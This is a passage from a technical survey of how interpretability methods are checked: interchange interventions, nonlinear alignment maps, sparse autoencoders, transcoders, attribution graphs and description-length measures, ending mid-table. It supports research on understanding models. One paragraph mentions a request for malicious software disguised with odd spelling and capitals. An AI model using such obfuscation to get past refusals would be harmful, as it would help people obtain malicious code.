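Swapping from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along the remainder changes it only to 1.8, a fifth of the effect. The illusory direction, which combines the first two units of the same network, keeps two fifths of its effect, so the wrong direction does better on this check. Rescaling each remainder to length 1 doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect.

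Wu and colleagues argue that inputs will naturally cause some variation in directions that the next layer ignores, so a real representation may well overlap with those directions. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The directions in MLP layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%, compared with about 85% in their own work on Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the logit difference fell, but it can fall substantially without changing the answer.

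The reply shows that the check is unreliable, but it doesn't show that directions found by DAS belong to the network's normal computation. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this directly in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether the intervention's success depended on them.

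DAS relied heavily on the pathways. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", pathways that made individual neurons behave abnormally supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of successful interventions. Measuring the distance from the altered activation to its nearest natural neighbor was worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a pathway. Liu and Chen identified them better by restricting downstream neurons to their normal ranges and checking whether the decision changed. This test was less reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

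In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The share was about 30% for subject-verb agreement in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, but there Liu and Chen had prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real feature. Ordinary searches therefore probably don't use this kind of pathway often, though the detector could have missed pathways that work through unusual combinations of neuron activations.

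### When the map can be anything

A rotation can find a variable only if the network encodes it along straight directions. Some small recurrent networks don't encode information this way, so Geiger and colleagues' theory also allows nonlinear alignment maps, provided they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no further restriction, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

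- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that activations identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from them even if the network never does. The third means that after a swap, some activation will always produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and the map can supply that activation, in effect running the algorithm itself.

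Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using invertible neural networks. On the indirect object task, their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA. They achieved perfect IIA on Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task, so alignment did not require the fifth assumption. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Scores from rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

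The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but the map may not be learnable from limited data. One algorithm for comparing pairs of inputs stayed near 50% IIA even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small. The indirect object map failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, though many of the maps generalized to new examples similar to those seen in training.

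### Which restriction is justified

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the feature linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. Such a map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, and an alignment that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help with that. On this view, the case for linear maps rests on evidence that the variables found with them help predict behavior on new versions of a task. The right restriction on maps may depend on the kind of network and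 task.

However, linearity alone is not enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, searched Pythia-1B for a rule under which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one. No competent model of English follows this rule, but Pythia-1B has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can join them. Swapping in an activation from a sentence about a woman then makes a plural verb more likely. Unlike a dormant direction, the direction that controls the verb may be active in normal use, so looking for unnatural activations may not reveal the error.

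The map needed very little freedom, only a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear adjustment of two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the paper proves that they can produce the same kind of false match under stricter conditions.

The same problem arose with a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, swapping this variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly freer map succeeded. Yet removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and the same method could make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backup mechanisms could hide the damage from removal.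 But the failure with rotations may have been the right result, in which case loosening the restriction until the score improved would have produced a false explanation.

For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the direction that changed the verb. In the two false cases, the corresponding directions were perpendicular. Comparing these directions is more informative than knowing whether the map is linear. Success on held-out examples can't replace this comparison, because the false alignments also worked on those examples. A researcher can also run the same search on an untrained network, or for a rule the network could not plausibly follow, and report those scores beside the main one. If those scores are also high, the search would have found a match whether or not the network used the algorithm.

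## Loss recovered under replacement models, and attribution graphs

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions require a researcher to propose an account of the network first, which is difficult when nobody knows what the network is doing. Many researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first and then study the imitation. They can easily measure how closely the imitation matches the original, but it is much harder to tell whether it works the same way.

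### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Individual neurons are often poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

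$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce. Training favors small errors and few active features. For the language model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

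A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. Transcoders also make computations easier to trace. In an MLP layer, the effect of one feature on a later one depends on the nonlinear responses of thousands of neurons. Replacing those neurons with transcoder features makes the direct effect of one feature on another simple to calculate.

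Transcoders may also find features closer to the ones the model uses. *Sparse Transformer* compared a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder on a model whose features were known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder receives the same activation it has to reproduce, so it can reproduce it using features that are convenient but play no part in the model's computation.

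### What "95% recovered" means

To test a substitute, a researcher inserts its output into the network in place of the original activation and measures how much worse the network predicts text. The usual score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

This differs from Redwood Research's version in its zero point, which comes from ablating the activation instead of shuffling the labels.

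Suppose a model has a loss of 3.2, which rises to 3.6 with the substitute in place. If zero ablation gives a loss of 12.0, the substitute recovers (3.6 − 12.0) / (3.2 − 12.0), or 95%. If mean ablation gives a loss of 5.2, the same substitute recovers (3.6 − 5.2) / (3.2 − 5.2), or 80%. The network with the substitute makes the same predictions in both cases. The 0.4 increase in loss means the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about a third ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$).

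The zero-ablation scale is the more misleading of the two because mean ablation scores (5.2 − 12.0) / (3.2 − 12.0), or 77% of loss recovered, even though it explains nothing about how the activation varies.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no ablation baseline, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The measure is the computing power needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the altered one. With their autoencoder of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In the invented example, if ten times as much training lowered the loss by 0.4, the model with the substitute would also match one trained with 10% of the original computing power, whatever the ablated loss was. This measure is easier to interpret than a percentage of loss recovered, but it requires knowing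 how loss falls with training for that family of models.

Another common measure compares the activations themselves. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell\|^2}$$

where $y^\ell$ is the layer's true output, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the substitute's, and $\bar{y}^\ell$ is the average output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a substitute for all 36 MLP layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with about 1.2 million features in total and 360 active on each token. It left 27% of the variance unexplained. The FVU fell by about 11% of its value with each doubling of the number of features. If this trend held far beyond the range they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

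A lower FVU doesn't guarantee that the network behaves more like the original. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built an alternative to transcoders from the original neurons of Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and passed the result through a trained linear map. This model had a much higher FVU than the transcoders, but its output probabilities were closer to the original's. Adding more terms reduced the FVU without improving the outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. However, the comparison favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the original's outputs, while the transcoders had no such training.

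Good reconstruction also doesn't show that a network has learned anything. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which cannot do any task. On an automated test, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and the usual quality measures were broadly similar. Some of the structure in these features must therefore come from the text or the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. This makes an untrained network as useful a control here as it is in a search for alignments, though the results don't show that a trained model's features are meaningless.

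### What the remainder contains

Some of the unexplained remainder affects behavior, so it is not all noise. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to build circuits for choosing between singular and plural verbs. They included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as extra nodes to preserve all the information in the activations. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited the performance of circuits of any size. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

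Node counts make these circuits look simpler than they are, because an error node counts as one node, like a feature, but is a whole vector that can carry any information the features missed. Marks and colleagues also ignored the first third of each circuit when measuring faithfulness, because the early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences used different ones. For the circuits they interpreted by hand, they chose sizes small enough to annotate, 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

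Part of the remainder probably consists of concepts too rare for the dictionary to have learned. The remainder also varies by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the same number of active features in every layer, the FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. An average over layers can hide poor coverage in the middle of a network.

### Replacing every layer

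Most loss-recovered scores come from replacing one activation at a time. When a researcher replaces many layers together, each substitute after the first receives input that earlier substitutes have distorted. That input is unlike anything it was trained on, and it adds its own errors to the distortion.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with their best substitute, which had 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The substitute left only about 11.5% of each layer's output unexplained on average, but these modest errors added up across layers and changed the most likely token on the other half of the prompts.

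These figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting predictions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts from the paper's own tasks. A replacement model can make larger errors and still match the original on easy predictions, so this result doesn't show that replacement models became twice as good in a year.

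### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues did not try to explain the original model with a replacement that disagrees with it half of the time. They corrected the replacement separately for each prompt and then traced how it reached its answer. The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the tokens of one prompt led to one output through a series of features. They built it as follows:

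1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features $a^{\ell'}$ of all layers up to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other. Also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.
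3. At every layer and position, add an error node equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's. The corrected model now reproduces the original's activations and output on this prompt exactly.
4. Draw an arrow from each source $s$ to each later feature or output $t$. For a feature, the arrow's strength is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection, $a_s w_{s \to t}$. A target's input is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows.
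5. Prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

One attribution graph shows how the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. These in turn activate features for saying "DAG".

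The error nodes make the corrected model match the original exactly, so a perfect match at this stage is not evidence for the explanation. The two models would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error nodes would then supply the entire MLP output.

Pruning then removes part of the explanation. For one acronym prompt, a light setting left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and 0.58. The diagrams in the paper are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a math problem. The published scores therefore cover the large graphs but not the short explanations people read.

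### The replacement and graph completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale each node's incoming arrows to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of arrows, the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

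With $t$ for the output and $e$ for the tokens of the prompt,

$$\text{replacement score} = \sum_e B_{t,e} \qquad \text{graph completeness score} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

where $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, and the output itself counts with a weight of 1. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. The graph completeness score measures how well the graph explains the immediate inputs of each important node.

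Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which determines the output. At each of these three steps, 10% of the input comes from an error node. The graph completeness score is 0.9, because every node is 90% explained. The replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73, because each step loses a tenth of what remains. With six such steps, the replacement score would fall to 0.53 and the graph completeness score would still be 0.9. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score even when much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes rather than the prompt.

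| Source | Original model | Substitute | Replacement | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | 18-layer model | Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, same prompt | 18-layer model | Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer transcoder | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, standard training | 0.589 | 0.897 |
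| Zhuo and colleagues, 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, budget shared across layers | 0.617 | 0.902 |

*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents free software for training cross-layer transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues changed how training limits the number of active features. They set a fixed total for each token, which the transcoder divides among the layers. Most of the active features were in the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest, and in some early layers. Differences between rows from different papers mean little, because the models and prompts also differ.

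Both scores depend on how many features are active. The standard transcoder in Zhuo and colleagues' comparison had the highest FVU of the four they tested, 32%, but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute the high score to its 452 active features per token, which gave influence more routes around the error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that using every neuron of the original MLP layers gives a replacement score of 1. The whole network therefore passes this test perfectly, as it passes ablation tests, so a score means little unless the number of active features is reported with it.

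Neither score measures whether the feature labels are right. Ameisen and colleagues found that even for addition, where they could check a feature on every possible input, they had made many labeling mistakes. They had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Correcting the label did not change the graph's scores.

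### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is attention. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out the induction mechanism, which finds "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options without showing how the model identified that option as correct.

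The same would happen with indirect object identification, where the S-inhibition heads work by steering attention. An attribution graph would show an arrow from "Mary" to "Mary" without explaining how the model chose between the names. It could still score well, because frozen attention doesn't count as an error. Zhuo and colleagues would not have found the problem with their 100 prompts, because they excluded every prompt that already contained the answer.

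The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in 2024, has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

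On some prompts, error nodes leave little of the graph to interpret. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused. Safety researchers would most want an explanation for unusual prompts like this one.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that the method gave the researchers "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It adds that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, but it may be more useful than the two scores because it measures how often the graph explained something a person wanted to know.

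### Testing a graph by perturbing the original

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so anything it implies about the original model is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by changing features in the original model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", along with a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

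Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unaffected, as the graph predicted. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This second test is close to an interchange intervention and is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state.

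However, not every successful perturbation is evidence for the graph. In these tests, the researchers hold the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values calculated in advance. Up to that layer, a feature's direct effect on another must agree with the graph, because both come from the same weights and the same frozen attention. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Only the effects on C and on the output test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the output the most important.

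The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the perturbation. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They suspect that stronger changes are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, but it means the tests mostly confirm the direction of an effect, not its size.

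Some results fit the proposed mechanism only loosely. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

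Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the 18-layer model's graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, although some of this agreement was probably guaranteed in advance. They then made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement and compared the responses layer by layer. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in size.

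Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but responded to changes no more faithfully, and in some tests slightly less faithfully. This is a reason not to use reconstruction as a measure of progress, since a researcher who only trained a larger dictionary would have seen every standard score improve.

### Matching the output by a different computation

A substitute can reproduce every output of a layer and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a deliberately preliminary note from Anthropic, shows how this can happen. The "layer" in his example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

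$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random lists learns one feature for the positive values of each number and another for the negative values.

Olah then repeated one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, throughout the training data. The correct solution needs three active features for this list, one for each 1. The transcoder found a cheaper solution, a single feature that recognizes the whole list and outputs it:

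$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original layer has no such mechanism. The transcoder memorized the list because training rewards it for using few features. This happened even when the list made up only 5% of the data. It happened more readily when the list appeared more often or when training favored sparsity more strongly.

The difference appears when the input changes. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorizing feature has activation 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$ and gives the right output, (1, 1, 1). If the first number changes to 0, the correct output is (0, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 2 − 2 = 0, so it contributes nothing to any of the three outputs. An attribution graph built on this feature would falsely show that each output depends on all three inputs.

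Olah suggests detecting such errors with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers of $p$, the tables are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs match perfectly, but the cosine similarity between the two tables is only 0.58.

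Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found this in a small logical model with a known mechanism. Suppose one layer computes "A and B", and the next combines the result with C. A cross-layer feature can detect all three conditions at the first layer and write the answer directly into the second layer's output, without needing a feature for the intermediate step.

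Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues consider this an advantage because readers have fewer steps to follow, but acknowledge that it hides any real interaction between the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features along the chain.

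This kind of shortening raises the replacement score, whether or not it is faithful. If each step loses 10% to error nodes, a true path of four steps scores 0.66, but a false path of two steps scores 0.81. Part of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders on this score may therefore come from skipped steps. The perturbation tests don't settle this, because the responses of the two kinds of transcoder had broadly similar directions. The bias makes the "Texas" step in the Dallas example more credible than the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", because a method that tends to remove steps is unlikely to have added the first but could have produced the second.

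### How much of a transcoder matches the real layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the Jacobian test to real models. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the true one was about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from what they call neuron features, each of which closely copies a single neuron of the original layer. These features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other features together scored about 0.05.

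Olah points out that if a feature is spread over ten neurons, the layer's Jacobian will also reflect the other things those neurons represent, which a good explanation should leave out. Superposition could therefore explain a similarity well below 1, but it is less clear why features that supposedly capture concepts spread over many neurons contribute so little.

The other features also depended heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder. About half of these matched features were neuron features, and together the matched features accounted for 14% of all activations. In one training setup, the features that did not copy neurons had often stayed close to their random starting directions.

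Neuron features can also be the ones that matter to behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. But Shabalin and Piotrowski tested general faithfulness only with the Jacobian, which covers small changes, and mostly for transcoders that replace a single layer. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. In two of these, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be least like any neuron.

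### Attempts at a remedy

Olah tried adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Comparing the two tables in full would take a lot of compute, but comparing how they act on random vectors gives an estimate with much less. In the absolute-value example, the memorizing feature disappeared, although the features that replaced it were slightly wrong. A transcoder can artificially improve the match by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which change the Jacobian without adding much to the sparsity penalty. Superposition also makes a perfect match the wrong target, and Olah doesn't claim to know how close the match should be.

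Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialized each feature in the direction of a real neuron. After training, 92% of the features still read from a direction fairly similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization. Training also converged faster. But this similarity is weak evidence of faithfulness. If features tend to stay near where they start, features that start at neurons will resemble neurons whether or not the resemblance helps explain the layer.

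Attribution graphs can also use the original neurons instead of a learned substitute for the MLP layers. The neurons are certainly part of the network's computation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Their weaker activations were harder to interpret, and neurons almost never represented specific two-word phrases, which transcoders captured easily. At the sparsity levels researchers normally use, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from the best transcoders. A researcher choosing by that score would pick the transcoder, even though the score doesn't measure whether its features compute what the layer computes.

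## Description length and proof length

A penalty for size would stop the whole network from passing as its own explanation, but used alone it would favor explanations too vague to be useful. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, from information theory, measures size and error in the same unit, bits. Gauderis and colleagues apply it to explanations:

$$L(\text{behavior}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behavior} \mid \text{explanation})$$

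An explanation's description length is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct its errors. The best explanation has the smallest total.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 100,000 sentences on which Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small. The sender has to communicate which of the two names the model prefers in each. If a character of text and a parameter of the network each take 8 bits, the rough costs are:

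| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network (124 million parameters) | 1 billion | 0 | 1 billion |
| A lookup table | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| "A mathematical function" | 200 | 100,000 | 100,200 |
| The three-step algorithm | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |

The algorithm is wrong on 0.7% of the sentences, and identifying these exceptions costs $100{,}000 \times H(0.007) \approx 6{,}000$ bits. Here $H(p)$ is the average number of bits needed to record whether an event with probability $p$ happened:

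$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Both trivial explanations and the vague one take far more bits than the algorithm, but this result depends on the amount of data. With only 500 sentences, the lookup table would take 500 bits, fewer than the algorithm.

The false last-name interpretation, "Find the name mentioned last and output the other one", is a harder case. It makes the same predictions on this dataset and takes about half as many characters to state, so it has the lowest total. A bit count based only on these outputs would therefore rank a false explanation above the true one.

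A short description of a network's outputs does not explain how the network produces them. If a network always answers "TRUE", the shortest description of its behavior is "always TRUE", whatever its internal mechanism. Researchers have therefore applied description length to activations, to the structure of the computation and, in some work, to the decomposition of a network's parameters.

### Sparse autoencoders as a code

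Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send activations. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the dictionary of feature directions once, so that the receiver can rebuild the activations. If $L_0$ of $D$ features are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

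$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Suppose 50 of 16,384 features are active on a token. Identifying each active feature takes 14 bits ($2^{14} = 16{,}384$) and specifying its strength takes 8, so describing the token's activation takes 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. Sending the activation directly, as 768 numbers at 8 bits each, would take 6,144 bits.

The dictionary takes 16,384 × 768 × 8 bits, or about 101 million bits, to store. Using it saves 5,044 bits per token, so the savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 20,000 tokens. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on far more text than that, so the dictionary adds almost nothing to the description length per token.

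Ayonrinde and colleagues made a similar calculation for published GPT-2 autoencoders, with 65 active features out of 25,000. Describing the features took 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. They also considered the opposite extreme, a lookup table for activations that has one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. They report a description length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405. The dictionary would also be impossibly large.

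The comparison with raw activations is not on equal terms, as Ayonrinde and colleagues partly acknowledge. The features reproduce 93% of the variance, while the raw numbers reproduce all of it. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code for the raw numbers that tolerated the same 7% error would need at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9 \text{ bits per number}$$

or about 1,500 bits per token. A better code could shorten the 1,405 bits too, but most of the apparent saving comes from the tolerated error. The case for sparse features therefore depends less on compression than on whether people can read them.

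Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that features are readable only if they have "independent additivity", meaning that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the results. Otherwise, understanding 25,000 features could require checking more than 300 million pairs. Ordinary sparse autoencoders meet this condition because they add feature directions together, but a decoder that combined features nonlinearly would not.

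In experiments on images of handwritten digits, researchers trained autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error and compared the description lengths. Narrow autoencoders needed many active features, which looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide ones needed few, but these resembled whole digits from the dataset, and identifying which were active took more bits. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, with features that resembled pen strokes and could be reused in several digits. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers themselves judged strokes to be the right features.

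Description length can also discourage a known problem with sparse autoencoders, called feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains many narrow versions of one concept. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both":

| | Active features per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| A and B coincide on 1% of tokens: two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
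| A and B coincide on 1% of tokens: three features | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| A and B coincide on 9% of tokens: two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| A and B coincide on 9% of tokens: three features | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The usual training objective rewards having few active features, so it favors splitting whether or not A and B usually occur together. Description length favors splitting only when they do.

A short code for activations can misrepresent the computation. In Olah's absolute-value example, a transcoder used one feature to output a memorized list that the real layer computed with three mechanisms. Sending one active feature takes about a third as many bits as sending three, so the false feature would also score better on description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues also count only the bits for the features, not for a written account of what each one means, so a wrong label would not change the score.

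### Adding up parts and connections

Gauderis and colleagues extend the count to the structure of a computation. They draw a model as a diagram of parts joined by wires and define the compositional description length as

$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{f} L(f)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{L(\text{interpreting the parts})}_{\text{interpretation}}$$

where $f$ ranges over the parts. Because researchers have the whole network available, Gauderis and colleagues do not trade length against accuracy. They set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it.

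Their example is a small linear model that takes 64 numbers and classifies an animal and its color. They charge 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each part or wire:

| Decomposition | Wiring | Parameters | Total |
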